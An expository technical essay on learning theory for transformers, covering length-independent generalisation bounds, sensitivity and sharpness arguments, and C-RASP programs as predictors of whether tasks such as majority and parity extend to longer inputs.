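Theorists have proved several bounds for transformers that do not depend on input length. Under such a bound, a network trained and tested on strings of 20 symbols has the same error limit as one trained and tested on strings of 200, if both learn the same task from the same number of examples. These bounds do not guarantee length generalisation, in which a network trained on strings of 20 symbols must handle strings of 200.

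A network with the misplaced cut of 0.545 makes no mistakes at length 11, so its errors on training strings and on new strings of that length are both zero, and it satisfies any bound on the difference between them. But at length 301 it is right only about 55 per cent of the time.

### The generalisation gap

A network's loss measures how wrong its answers are, and the generalisation gap is the difference between its average loss on the training examples and on new examples from the same source. For a network fixed in advance, the gap is only sampling noise. With 300 examples, the measured accuracy of a network that guesses is typically off by about 3 percentage points. Training widens the gap because it picks the weights that do best on the training examples, and some of that success may be luck. A lucky match is more likely when training can choose from more behaviours.

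Rademacher complexity measures this freedom of choice. Each of the m training inputs gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and we choose the network in the class whose outputs match the signs best. Its score is the average over the inputs of output times sign. The Rademacher complexity is the average of this score over many random draws of the signs. It is 0 for a class with only one network and 1 for a class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1. Random signs follow no rule, so a high value means that the class can fit noise.

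Truong (2024), in *On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers*, gives the standard link between the two quantities. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class has a gap of at most

2R + 4c√(2 log(4/δ)/m),

where R is the Rademacher complexity of the networks' losses and c is the largest possible loss. With 300 examples, 95 per cent confidence and a loss between 0 and 1, the second term alone is 0.68. Bounds of this kind are therefore useful mainly for how they scale, and they say little about the size of the gap in a small experiment.

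Theorists usually estimate R using covering numbers. A class of networks is infinite because weights are real numbers, but many networks behave almost identically on the training inputs. The covering number at precision ε is the length of the shortest list of functions such that every network in the class has a function on the list that stays within ε of it on every training input. R is roughly proportional to the square root of the logarithm of this number, divided by √m.

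The cut model is a simple example of a model with a length-independent bound. As the cut moves from 0 to 1, the labels of 300 strings change at most 300 times, so all possible cuts produce at most 301 label patterns. R is therefore at most √(2 ln 301 / 300), or about 0.20, whether the strings have 20 symbols or 20,000. The same bound applies to a cut that is right at every length and to one that fails at length 301.

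### From a logarithm of the length to none

A transformer has far more freedom than a single cut and processes n vectors for each string, so a naive count would make the list grow quickly with n. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021) proved in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* that, for networks with bounded weights, the logarithm of the covering number grows only with log(mn).

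Most of the length dependence disappears because attention weights add up to 1. A head's value matrix turns each symbol's vector into the vector that the head averages. If replacing this matrix with a slightly different one from the list moves each of the n resulting vectors by at most ε, their weighted average also moves by at most ε, whereas a plain sum could move by nε.

Errors in the attention scores behave in much the same way. If every score changes by at most ε, the softmax weights change by at most 2ε in total, however many there are, and the head's output changes by at most 2ε times the size of the largest value vector. The bound depends only on the largest score error at any position, so errors do not accumulate as the string gets longer.

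The list still has to work for every vector in the training set, and m strings of n symbols contain mn vectors. Edelman and colleagues use a cover for linear maps, and the logarithm of its size grows with the logarithm of the number of vectors, which is why the bound contains log(mn). For 300 strings, log(mn) rises from 8.7 at length 20 to 11.0 at length 200. The limit on the gap depends on the square root of log(mn), so it rises by about 12 per cent.

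Trauger and Tewari (2024), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, removed this last dependence by using covers of bounded linear maps whose size does not grow with the number of input vectors. Such covers exist because we can list matrices instead of their outputs on particular vectors. Suppose two matrices W and W′ are so close that Wx and W′x differ by at most δ times the length of x, for every x. If no input vector is longer than B, the outputs differ by at most δB. A list of matrices with spacing ε/B therefore covers the outputs to within ε for any number of input vectors.

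The list need not be long if the entries of the matrix are limited. Trauger and Tewari limit what *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) calls the mixed (1,1)-norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Let this sum be at most S. The matrix is then a weighted average of very simple matrices, each of which is all zeros or has a single non-zero entry, S or −S. Some average of just t simple matrices comes within S/√t of it, a result known as Maurey's lemma. To reach precision ε on vectors of length up to B, t = (SB/ε)² is enough. If the matrix has M entries, there are 2M + 1 simple matrices to choose from, so

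log(length of list) ≤ (SB/ε)² · log(2M + 1).

The bound no longer depends on the number of input vectors, but it does depend on the size of the matrix. For a matrix with 64 rows and 64 columns, log(2M + 1) is 9.0, which is more than log(mn) for 300 strings of length 20 but less than for 300 strings of length 200. The comparison is inexact because the two bounds limit the weights in different ways, but it suggests that the improvement is modest unless the data set is large or the sequences are very long.

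### The one-layer bound

Once the logarithm of the covering number is at most C/ε², a standard argument that Edelman and colleagues also use limits the gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

c₀L√(C/m) · (1 + log(A√(m/C))) + 2b√(log(1/δ)/(2m)).

Here c₀ is a fixed constant, L is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the output, A is the largest possible output and b is the largest possible loss. The length-independent result for one layer has this form, and its C does not contain n. C depends on the limits on the weights that compute the scores, the values and the final answer, on the size of the largest input vector, on the steepness of the activation function and on the logarithm of the matrix sizes. For fixed C, the bound shrinks in proportion to (log m)/√m. It also covers a common way of training language models, in which the network predicts a hidden word.

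*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) gives a bound in which the number of examples required grows exponentially with depth and polynomially with the weight limits.

Later bounds shrink faster as the number of examples, m, grows. Truong removed the factor log m for one layer, and his bound is also tighter when the weight matrices have low rank, meaning that they combine only a few independent directions. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, reached a rate of about 1/m. Halving a bound at that rate takes about twice as many examples, compared with four times as many for a bound proportional to 1/√m. Their bound limits the excess error, which is how much worse the trained network does than the best possible predictor.

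A bound described as length-independent can still depend on length through its assumptions. Li and colleagues limit the norm of the whole input, a matrix with one row per symbol, and the main constant in their one-layer bound is proportional to that limit. If a one is the vector (1, 0) and a zero is (0, 1), a string of n ones has a norm of √n, which is 4.5 at length 20 and 14.1 at length 200. The constant therefore grows with length on binary strings. Edelman and colleagues avoid this by limiting the norm of each symbol's vector separately.

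### Where the length goes

Length-independent bounds hold for networks whose weights stay within fixed limits. The same task may require larger weights on longer inputs, and the number of training examples needed can then grow with length.

An argument from Edelman and colleagues shows that, for some tasks, the number of training examples needed must grow with sequence length. Suppose the label depends on nine positions and the learner does not know which. There are 167,960 possible sets of nine at length 20, and about 1.2 × 10^15 at length 200. Each binary label gives at most one bit of information about the set, so identifying it takes at least 18 examples at length 20 and at least 51 at length 200. If the positions have no special order, no training method can do better.

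The weights also have to change as the length n grows. If a single head gives the nine relevant positions one score and all the others a lower score, the difference between the scores must be ln(n − 9) to keep 90 per cent of the attention on the nine. This is 2.4 at length 20 and 5.3 at length 200. In the constructions that Edelman and colleagues use for tasks like this, the size of the query weights grows with the logarithm of the length. They also warn that if the network learns its table of position encodings, the logarithm of the covering number could grow in proportion to n.

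Yang, Srebro and Li studied the VC dimension of transformers with no limits on the weights. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class of networks can label in every possible way, and it determines how many examples learning requires in the worst case. For transformers with hard attention, W weights, L layers and inputs of length n, it is at most proportional to LW log(nW), and they found networks that nearly reach this limit. Because log n multiplies the number of weights, learning requires more examples per weight as inputs get longer.

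In their construction, the extra capacity comes from a table in the input that lists every possible pattern of B labels, one per position. The weights determine which position a head looks up. An input of n positions can hold all patterns of about log₂ n labels, so one lookup can fix 4 labels at length 20 and 7 at length 200. Length independence therefore results from limiting the weights and is not automatic for transformers.

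The logarithm can also disappear when the input itself identifies the relevant positions. *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which each output depends on q positions named in the prompt. The number of examples needed by a one-layer transformer with at least q heads barely depends on length, while the number needed by a recurrent network grows as a power of the length. The transformer learns to use the positions named in the prompt, so it does not have to discover a fixed set of positions from the labels.

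### The sparse-majority experiment

Trauger and Tewari tested their theory on a version of majority in which only nine fixed positions count. They trained new transformers for each of several lengths from 20 to 200, using 300 sequences per length. They ran each setting five times and kept the best epoch (pass through the training data). Neither the generalisation gap nor the size of the weights showed a trend with length.

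This is consistent with both a length-independent bound and the earlier one. Over these lengths, log(mn) raises the earlier bound on the gap by only about 12 per cent, which five runs per length could easily miss. Keeping the best epoch may also hide overfitting that sets in later.

The task is also easy at every length they tried. With fair random bits, each of the nine relevant symbols agrees with the label 64 per cent of the time, and every other symbol agrees 50 per cent of the time. A learner that picked the nine positions that agreed with the label most often in 300 examples would find the right set almost every time at length 20 and about four times in five at length 200. The experiment would have been more informative with fewer examples, near the point where learning starts to fail. Edelman and colleagues did this for the AND of three hidden bits. At length 400, their transformer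 overfitted with 100 examples and learned the rule with 200, and the number of examples it needed grew more slowly than the length.

The flat weight norms are more surprising, since a network that singles out nine positions needs larger score differences in longer strings. The norms may have stayed flat because the random starting weights made up most of the total.

Sparse majority also lacks the features that make ordinary majority hard to extend. The number of relevant symbols, nine, is odd, so there are no ties to shift the cut, and with fair bits the labels are balanced 50/50 at every length. The label does not depend on the other symbols, which number 11 of 20 in the shortest strings and 191 of 200 in the longest. The closest votes are always 4 to 5, so the fraction of ones among the relevant symbols is never between 0.444 and 0.556. A cut at 0.545, which fails for ordinary majority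 on long strings, would therefore classify every string correctly here.

Most importantly, each model in the experiment was tested only at the length it was trained on. A rough calculation suggests that accuracy could fall at longer lengths. With its cut at 1/2, the head with a score difference of 2.4 from the previous example is right on more than 99.9 per cent of random strings at length 20. If new positions get the same low score as the existing irrelevant ones, then at length 200 the nine relevant symbols get only 34 per cent of the attention, the other 191 get the rest, and accuracy falls to about 89 per cent. This drop would not change the generalisation gap at length 20, and a new network trained at length 200 could still learn the task well.

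Zhu and Chiang's experiment on ordinary majority does address extrapolation, because they tested the same weights at up to ten times the longest training length.

### Training on a mixture of lengths

Some newer bounds allow the training sequences to differ in length. *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré, 2026) gives a bound on prediction error that contains no factor for the maximum length. But the test sequences must come from the same distribution as the training sequences, so lengths that are rare in training are also rare in testing.

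Their sequences also have to be increasingly fine samples of a curve over a fixed period, like a temperature record taken every hour and then every minute. As n grows, neighbouring values must get closer together. A random binary string breaks this condition because about half of its neighbouring pairs of symbols differ, however long it is. Furuya and colleagues make the same distinction and find that text embeddings do not fit the model as physical time series do.

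The guarantee is also weak in practice. For inputs with one number per position and the simplest smoothness setting, the error bound shrinks in proportion to the cube root of (log log m)/(log m), where m is the number of examples. Increasing m from a million to a trillion reduces this factor only from 0.58 to 0.49.

### Bounds on the number and the length of examples

A result on a related task shows that a transformer can generalise to new inputs of its training length but not to longer ones. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*, trained a one-layer transformer to average a few vectors whose positions the input specifies. They proved that gradient descent learns the task, and that the error on longer inputs also goes to zero if the network draws new random position encodings each time. In their experiments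 with fixed encodings, the error went to zero at the training length but not at longer ones. Their proof assumes unlimited training data, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the difference.

Other guarantees for longer inputs also don't account for the number of training examples. Izzo and colleagues, for instance, assume that the learned network is nearly right on every string up to some length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn) gives a single bound that accounts for both longer inputs and the number of examples. It applies to transformers that round every number to a fixed precision and have no position encodings.

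Henry and colleagues imagine an automaton that reads a string and tracks whether the learned network and the correct one have disagreed yet. At fixed precision, this automaton can never return to a state it has left, so it moves along a chain of length at most C. If the two networks agree on every string of up to C symbols, they agree on all strings.

With a sample of m random strings of up to N symbols, the error at every length from N upwards is, with high probability, at most

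K / (m · a(N)),

where K depends on the sizes of the networks, the precision and the required confidence. For an alphabet of s symbols, a(N) is the probability of at least C successes in N independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. It is a lower limit on the share of strings that are long and varied enough to take the automaton to the end of its chain. Shorter strings may say nothing about what happens later.

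The table below shows the trade-off for a binary alphabet and C = 10. The last two columns give the number of strings and the total number of symbols for the same guarantee, as multiples of the number of strings that would be enough if a(N) were 1.

| Training length N | a(N) | Strings needed | Symbols needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 10,240 |
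| 15 | 15.1% | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 58.8% | 1.7 | 34 |
| 25 | 88.5% | 1.1 | 28 |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 1.0 | 40 |

Increasing the length from 10 to 20 symbols cuts the number of strings about 600-fold. Beyond about 25 symbols, extra length mostly wastes computation. Below C, the theorem gives no guarantee for any number of strings.

Henry and colleagues found the same pattern in transformers trained with Adam and tested at five times the training length. One task was to decide whether every letter of a 15-letter alphabet had appeared. If the letters are equally likely, seeing all 15 takes about 50 letters on average, so a set of short strings contains few or no positive examples. Longer training strings greatly reduced the number of examples the networks needed. The theory is less useful for predicting actual numbers, because its constants are enormous at the precision of ordinary training.

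The theorem does not apply to ordinary majority, because fixed-precision transformers cannot compute it. An automaton that never returns to an earlier state cannot follow a tally that goes up and down. In the cut model, though, the same trade-off is easy to calculate. Odd-length strings of up to 51 symbols leave the cut uncertain by about 0.01 on either side of 1/2, however many are sampled. In strings of length 10,001, each of the two closest possible vote splits has a probability of about 0.8 per cent. A random sample of 300 such strings therefore has about an 83 per cent chance of containing both, in which case the cut must lie within 0.00005 of 1/2.

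## Which whole-sequence tasks extend to longer inputs

Longer training strings narrow the range of possible cuts for majority, but on some tasks a transformer fails almost as soon as the test strings are longer than the training strings. Transformers that Zhou and colleagues trained on parity did no better than chance on strings only five symbols longer than any in training, whereas accuracy on majority falls slowly as strings get longer. The difference can't be explained by the label depending on every symbol or by the rule staying the same at every length, since both are true of both tasks. Researchers have tried to explain it by how often changing a single symbol changes the answer, and by whether a transformer can express the rule as a short program.

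### How often one symbol decides the answer

A rule's sensitivity on a string is the number of single flips that change the label, and its average sensitivity at length n is the mean over all strings of that length. For parity the average is n, because every flip changes the label. For the first-symbol task it is 1. For majority at odd lengths, a single flip can change the label only when the vote is decided by one. Such strings make up about 1.6/√n of all strings and have a sensitivity of (n + 1)/2, so the average is about 0.8√n.

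| n | Parity | Majority | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 51 | 51 | 5.7 | 1 |
| 511 | 511 | 18.0 | 1 |
| 10,001 | 10,001 | 79.8 | 1 |

Flipping a randomly chosen symbol in a random string of length 511 always changes the parity, but it changes the majority only 3.5 per cent of the time.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) connects this number to how precisely training has to set a transformer's weights. Without layer normalisation, flipping one symbol changes the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by n, because each symbol has only a small share of the attention. To change its answer after one flip in a long string, the network has to amplify that small difference. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides a vector by its standard deviation, which can be tiny. In the hand-built majority network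 of Merrill and colleagues, the standard deviation is |d|/2, so on the closest votes at length 501, layer normalisation multiplies its input by 1,002.

Let B be the product of these amplification factors over all layers. Hahn and Rofin prove that

C × (average of B²) ≥ (average sensitivity)/√(n log n) − H/n,

where H is the number of attention heads and C is a constant that depends on the size of the weights. For parity, the first term on the right rises from 3.6 at length 51 to 9.1 at length 511, so either the weights or the amplification must keep growing with length. For majority it falls from 0.40 to 0.32. Majority needs strong amplification only on nearly tied strings, which are rare.

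Large amplification is fragile, because a small change to the weights usually moves the standard deviation away from its tiny value. Hahn and Rofin measure the fragility by adding a random vector of length ρ to the weights and averaging the squared change in the output over all strings. They call this the sharpness. For a network with outputs of +1 and −1 and a width more than 12 times its number of layers, they prove that the sharpness on long enough strings is at least about

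(average sensitivity)/n,

however small ρ is. A correction to this bound shrinks exponentially with the width. For parity the bound is close to 1, which is the squared error of a network that outputs 0 on every string. For majority it is about 0.8/√n, which tends to zero, so the theorem gives no useful limit.

Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained transformers on one length at a time, from 4 to 30 symbols, with ten random starts for each length and task, and measured the sharpness of the networks that fitted the task. Sharpness rose steadily with length on parity, but on majority and the first-symbol task it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on parity at length 25, sharpness jumped when the loss suddenly fell. When a network instead wrote out the parity of each successive prefix, so that no single step was sensitive to many symbols, sharpness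 stayed low even at lengths around 300.

The theorem sets no length limit for majority, but any fixed shift of the cut eventually brings accuracy down to chance. Parity fails sooner. Suppose a network's estimate of the fraction of ones is off by 0.01. At length 100 this error amounts to one whole symbol, so every parity answer is wrong, while majority goes wrong only on ties, which are 8 per cent of random strings. By length 10,001, majority accuracy has also fallen to about 52 per cent. Hahn and Rofin's lengths were too short to show this, because at length 29 the cut can move by up to 0.017 without changing any label.

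### Margins, volume and nearly tied strings

Kövér and colleagues look at the whole distribution of sensitivities instead of the average. They also require the network's output to be at least ξ when the label is 1 and at most −ξ when it is 0, with the same positive margin ξ at every length.

Their first result is about transformers that keep the usual small constant inside layer normalisation. This constant limits how much layer normalisation can amplify a difference, so flipping one symbol in a string of length n changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of 1/n. To classify with margin ξ, a network must move its output by at least 2ξ when a flip changes the label, which is impossible for long enough strings. So no fixed transformer of this kind keeps a fixed margin at every length on majority, or on any other rule that gives both labels at long lengths.

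The hand-built majority network shows the margin shrinking. With the usual constant of 0.00001, its output on a string that the ones win by a single vote is:

| n | Output |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 51 | 0.95 |
| 501 | 0.30 |
| 10,001 | 0.016 |

Kövér and colleagues conclude that such a transformer becomes a constant function in the limit, but this is true only with the margin requirement. In exact arithmetic, the hand-built network's output has the correct sign at every length, so a classifier that uses only the sign makes no mistakes.

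They then set the constant to zero, which allows unlimited amplification. A fixed margin at every length is now possible, but only for weights that make some standard deviation extremely small, and such weights fill little of the parameter space. They prove that, for almost every setting of the weights, a network with D numbers per position and L layers has at least n^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings on which no single flip changes its answer, once n is large enough. With D = 64 and L = 2, this bound is n^10.75.

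A rule with fewer zero-sensitivity strings than the theorem's threshold has zero volume. The parity of any fixed set of positions has none, because flipping a symbol in the set always changes the answer. This covers both ordinary parity and the first-symbol task. Majority at length 100 has about 10^30 zero-sensitivity strings, 84 per cent of all strings, so the theorem does not exclude it. If we labelled every string by a coin toss, the resulting rule would have no zero-sensitivity strings about 37 per cent of the time, so the bias towards zero sensitivity comes from the transformer and not from a shortage of sensitive rules.

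Their conjecture that majority has positive volume is based on this count. In Zhu and Chiang's one-layer network, by contrast, the volume of exact solutions for majority falls towards zero as n grows, so the settings that solve it at every length have zero volume.

Unlike Zhu and Chiang's network, Kövér and colleagues' network can have many layers, uses layer normalisation and residual connections, has no log n factor and must keep a margin, so Zhu and Chiang's result does not formally contradict the conjecture. But layer normalisation only makes the output more decisive on each side of the cut and does not widen the interval in which the cut must fall.

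The lemma that made the conjecture look doubtful refutes it when D is more than about 4L. For any one nearly tied string of length n, the fraction of settings that change their answer after some single flip tends to zero as n grows. Every setting that solves majority is among these, so the settings that solve majority at every length have zero volume, like those that solve parity.

The tasks still differ at finite lengths, where Zhu and Chiang's volume stays positive for majority but is exactly zero for parity on all but short strings. This fits Kövér and colleagues' training results at length 100, where all their networks learned majority and the first-symbol task perfectly but failed to learn parity. They tested only on strings of that length, so the results give no evidence about longer ones.

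### Programs for transformers

Zhou and colleagues study the question using RASP, a programming language from 2021 whose programs translate into transformer weights. A RASP program has no loops, because a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a fixed number of steps. Each line either transforms every position separately or combines positions the way an attention head does.

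Some RASP programs are hard to learn or need different weights at each length, so Zhou and colleagues define a restricted version, RASP-L. Its numbers are bounded integers, and a program may compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one but may not do other arithmetic on positions. Halving a position, for example, would need an encoding that works the same way at length 20 and length 50, and training on short strings does not require a transformer to learn one.

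Zhou et al. (2023) conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to extend to longer inputs if the task has a short RASP-L program and the training data are varied enough to rule out shorter programs that fail at longer lengths. The conjecture is about the model's behaviour, and they do not claim that the trained weights match the program.

Zhou and colleagues' main example is counting from a to b, as in 2 3 4 5. Their program for this task finds the most recent start symbol and reads a and b, the two numbers after it. It then looks at the last number written, stops if this equals b, and otherwise writes the next number. They trained a model on outputs of up to 50 numbers and found near-perfect accuracy on outputs of 100. With training lengths of 60 or more, accuracy was near perfect up to 150, the longest length they tested. When all the training sequences had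 the same length, the model did not generalise to longer sequences at all.

This result is weaker evidence about tallying than the word "counting" suggests, because each step depends on only three earlier symbols: a, b and the last number written. The training endpoints also ranged from 0 to 155, so the model had already seen which number follows which over the whole range. The test outputs were longer but contained no new numbers.

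Finding the most frequent symbol is a better comparison for majority, because it requires counting each symbol. With an alphabet of 52 symbols and inputs that always had a single winner, all the models stayed perfectly accurate on sequences up to at least 10 symbols longer than those in training. Even models trained only on sequences of up to 10 symbols had a median accuracy of 50 per cent at length 60, where guessing would give about 2 per cent. Training on longer sequences raised this accuracy further.

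RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so researchers can show that a task has a program by writing one but can't prove that a task has none. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses C-RASP, which is formally defined. At each position i, a C-RASP program computes yes-or-no values and counts of how many positions up to i have some property. It can add, subtract and compare counts, and combine yes-or-no values with "and" and "not". Its answer is the last yes-or-no value it computes at the last position.

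Majority takes three lines:

- ones(i) = the number of positions up to i that hold a 1
- zeros(i) = the number of positions up to i that hold a 0
- M(i) = yes if ones(i) > zeros(i), otherwise no

On the string 1 0 1 1 0 the program gives:

| | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ones | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| zeros | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| M | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

Huang and colleagues use ≥ in the last line of the program, which labels ties 1. To turn the program into a transformer, they store a count c at position i as the fraction c/(i + 1), where the extra 1 accounts for a start symbol. The result is essentially the hand-built network of Merrill and colleagues, with a step function in place of layer normalisation.

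Plain C-RASP ignores position except for the order of the symbols. Huang and colleagues extend it with two kinds of position test. Periodic tests check the remainder when the position is divided by a fixed number, for example to tell whether the position is even. Local tests let a program look a fixed distance back, for example at the preceding symbol. Huang and colleagues prove that no program in either version computes parity.

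They also prove a general limit on what the extended programs can do. Suppose one person holds the first half of a string and another holds the second half. For any fixed program, the first person can send a message whose length grows only with log n, and the second can then work out every remaining value. Copying an arbitrary string is therefore impossible, since the message would have to contain the whole first half. Adding two long numbers is impossible too, because adding zero amounts to copying. Majority is within the limit, since the message only has to contain the two counts. Parity is also within it, since it needs only a single bit, so ruling out parity takes a separate proof.

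### A guarantee for an idealised learner

Huang and colleagues' main theorem guarantees that if a program for a task exists, an idealised kind of training will generalise to longer inputs. For each n, the learner considers transformers that accept inputs of up to n symbols and keeps those that give exactly the right output on every input of up to n/2 symbols. Among these it picks one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The score adds up the number of layers and heads, the number of binary digits in the weights, several measures of the weights' size, and a penalty on attention between positions that depends only on how far apart they are.

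If the task has an extended C-RASP program, there is some length N₀ such that, for every n above N₀, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs of up to n symbols, which is twice its training length. The argument relies on a limit on the complexity score, which leaves only finitely many distinct algorithms even though there are infinitely many transformers. Each wrong algorithm makes its first mistake at some finite length, so once the training length exceeds the longest of these, only correct algorithms remain.

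The limit on digits is essential. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with the rules "α times the number of ones is at least the number of zeros", which are the cut model in another form. Any two values of α give different answers on some long enough string, but infinitely many values lie close to 1, so no finite training length rules out all the wrong ones.

Penalising the number of digits also directly favours the correct threshold. Training strings of odd length up to 11 are consistent with any threshold between 5/11 and 6/11. In binary, 1/2 needs one digit after the point, and every other threshold in that range needs at least five. With training lengths up to 51, any other threshold needs at least seven. A learner that favoured short numbers would therefore choose 1/2 after seeing only short strings. Gradient descent does not favour short numbers, and a computer uses as much memory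 to store a weight of 0.5000 as one of 0.5078.

The other assumptions are also far from ordinary practice. The learner trains on all short inputs and fits them perfectly, whereas real training uses a sample and approaches a fit in small steps. The effect of position on the network's calculations must depend only on the distance between positions. Like Zhu and Chiang, Huang and colleagues multiply attention scores by log n, and they leave out layer normalisation.

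The theorem has a partial converse for tasks outside the extended language. The transformers need an ever higher complexity score to keep fitting such a task as n grows. For some schedules of training lengths, the learner then fails at infinitely many test lengths. These lengths may be much more than twice the training length, so the theorem does not rule out success at moderate lengths.

### What ordinary training did

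Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with AdamW on inputs of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on 2,000 inputs in each of two length ranges, 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. They compared networks with learned position encodings to networks with none. The tasks included binary majority, parity and an interleaved majority task, in which the symbols of three equal-length binary strings alternate. For example, 1 0 1, 0 0 1 and 1 1 0 become 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 0, and the correct answers are 1, 0 and 1. A program for this task has to count each string separately, which takes a periodic test to pick out every third position.

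| Task | Plain C-RASP program | Extended C-RASP program | In AC0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary majority | yes | yes | no |
| Interleaved majority | none found | yes | no |
| Most frequent of 26 letters | yes | yes | no |
| Sorting | yes | yes | yes |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | no | yes | yes |
| Copying, two symbols | no | no | yes |
| Addition | no | no | yes |
| Parity | no | no | no |

Networks with position encodings generalised to longer inputs on the tasks that have an extended program, and networks without encodings did so on the tasks that have a plain one. Binary majority generalised in both cases, interleaved majority only with encodings, and parity in neither. Whether a task belongs to AC0, the class of tasks that small circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve, did not match the results in this way.

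For binary majority, a network with one layer, one head and 16 numbers per position reached 100 per cent accuracy at the training lengths, with or without position encodings. For parity, a network with encodings, four layers and two heads also reached 100 per cent at the training lengths, so underfitting does not explain its failure on longer strings. Without encodings, no network of up to four layers fitted either parity or interleaved majority perfectly.

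Two design choices make the tests easier than they look. Huang and colleagues chose the network size and learning rate by accuracy at lengths 51 to 100, so only results at lengths 101 to 150 measure extension, and these lengths are at most 1.5 times the longest used in that choice. They also averaged over five runs that had fitted the training lengths perfectly, except for the largest network, whose runs they did not select this way.

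The majority test is also lenient. A network whose cut on the fraction of ones is just below 25/49, the worst cut that fits all strings of up to 50 symbols, still scores about 93 per cent on fair random strings of 101 to 150 symbols. Almost all its errors are on strings where ones have the smallest possible majority. High accuracy at these lengths therefore shows that a network is taking a vote over the whole string, but not that its cut is exactly 1/2.

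Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 17 languages that finite automata can recognise. They wrote extended programs for 13 of them and proved that no such program exists for the other four. Transformers generalised to longer strings on the 13 and failed to on the four. One of the four consists of the strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than a 2 is a 0. A two-state machine can recognise this language by tracking whether a 0 or a 1 appeared more recently.

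### How long the training strings must be

The theorem guarantees that N₀ exists but gives no value for it, and Huang and colleagues list estimating it as an open problem. For one-layer programs, Chen and colleagues have since supplied an estimate, a bound that grows with the square of the largest constant.

Majority belongs to the family of rules of the form "a times the number of ones exceeds b times the number of zeros", where a and b are whole numbers from 1 to K. With ties labelled 0, the wrong rule that is hardest to rule out has a = K − 1 and b = K. It first disagrees with majority at length 2K − 1, on strings with K ones and K − 1 zeros. For K = 6 this is the rule from the first section, "five times the ones exceeds six times the zeros", which fails at length 11. Training strings of up to 2K − 1 symbols are therefore enough to single out majority within this family, and this length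 is well within the general bound.

The calculation also shows why such bounds are of little use for a trained network, whose weights are not small whole numbers. A cut of 0.505 corresponds to a = 99 and b = 101, and its first error occurs at length 101. A cut of 0.5005 causes no errors until length 1,001. The bound covers networks with unrestricted weights only if K is enormous, which makes the required training length enormous too.

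*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* answers Huang and colleagues' question for two-layer programs. It proves that no procedure can compute a safe value of N₀ from a program's size, even though N₀ exists for each program.

### Deciding which automata have programs

Writing a C-RASP program for a task shows that the task is in C-RASP, but failing to find one doesn't show that it isn't. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that always determines whether a language recognised by a finite automaton is in plain C-RASP.

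The procedure works on the effects that strings have on an automaton. Reading a string takes the automaton from each starting state to an ending state, and two strings have the same effect if they lead to the same ending state from every starting state. For parity there are only two effects, leaving the state alone and swapping it. The effects combine when one string follows another, which makes them a monoid.

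A counter also has such a structure, in which a 1 adds one and a 0 subtracts one. Majority is the simplest case, since it needs only one counter and a check that the total is positive. Yang and colleagues prove that a language is in C-RASP exactly when a chain of counters, each able to use the results of earlier ones, can reproduce its structure. Their algorithm tests an automaton by removing one counter at a time from its structure. The language has a C-RASP program if what remains is simple enough for a single counter, and has none if a further removal changes nothing.

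The failure of parity has an algebraic explanation. Swapping the state twice restores it, so the effects of parity form a group, meaning that every effect can be undone by an effect in the same finite set. Repeatedly adding one to a counter never returns it to an earlier total, and C-RASP contains no finite group except the trivial one. C-RASP also excludes the flip-flop, the unit that remembers which of two signals came last, which underlies the language about the last 0 or 1. Groups and flip-flops are the standard building blocks in the classical theory of finite automata, so the theory's divisions do not match what transformers do well.

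The procedure can distinguish between tasks that look almost the same. Yang and colleagues compare strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa with strings built from ab and aabb. The two languages have very similar automata, but transformers trained on lengths up to 50 and tested on lengths up to 150 generalised far better on one of them. Across a broad set of such languages, membership in C-RASP predicted generalisation better than any earlier classification.

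The running time is polynomial in the number of effects, and an automaton with c states can have up to c^c effects. The procedure also decides only whether a program exists. Linking a program's existence to what training finds still depends on Huang and colleagues' idealised theorem and on experiments.

### Where theory and experiment disagree

Majority has a three-line program and is covered by Huang and colleagues' guarantee, yet Zhu and Chiang's networks, trained on lengths up to 51, averaged only 82.6 per cent at length 511. This is consistent with the guarantee, because 51 may be below N₀ and gradient descent is not the idealised learner. Huang and colleagues report successes only up to length 150, where even a badly placed threshold scores well. The existence of a program is therefore a good predictor of whether accuracy stays well above chance at a few times the training length, but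 a poor predictor of whether the network gets every close vote right.

The theories disagree on whether the first-symbol task extends to longer inputs. The task has a short C-RASP program, which looks for a 1 at a position where the count of all symbols so far is one. Zhu and Chiang's networks extended it perfectly, but in Kövér and colleagues' model its solutions have zero volume. The log n factor probably explains the difference. Zhu and Chiang include it, as do Huang and colleagues, but most practical transformers do not. Training an ordinary transformer on the first-symbol task and testing it at a hundred times its training length would show whether the negative result holds in practice.

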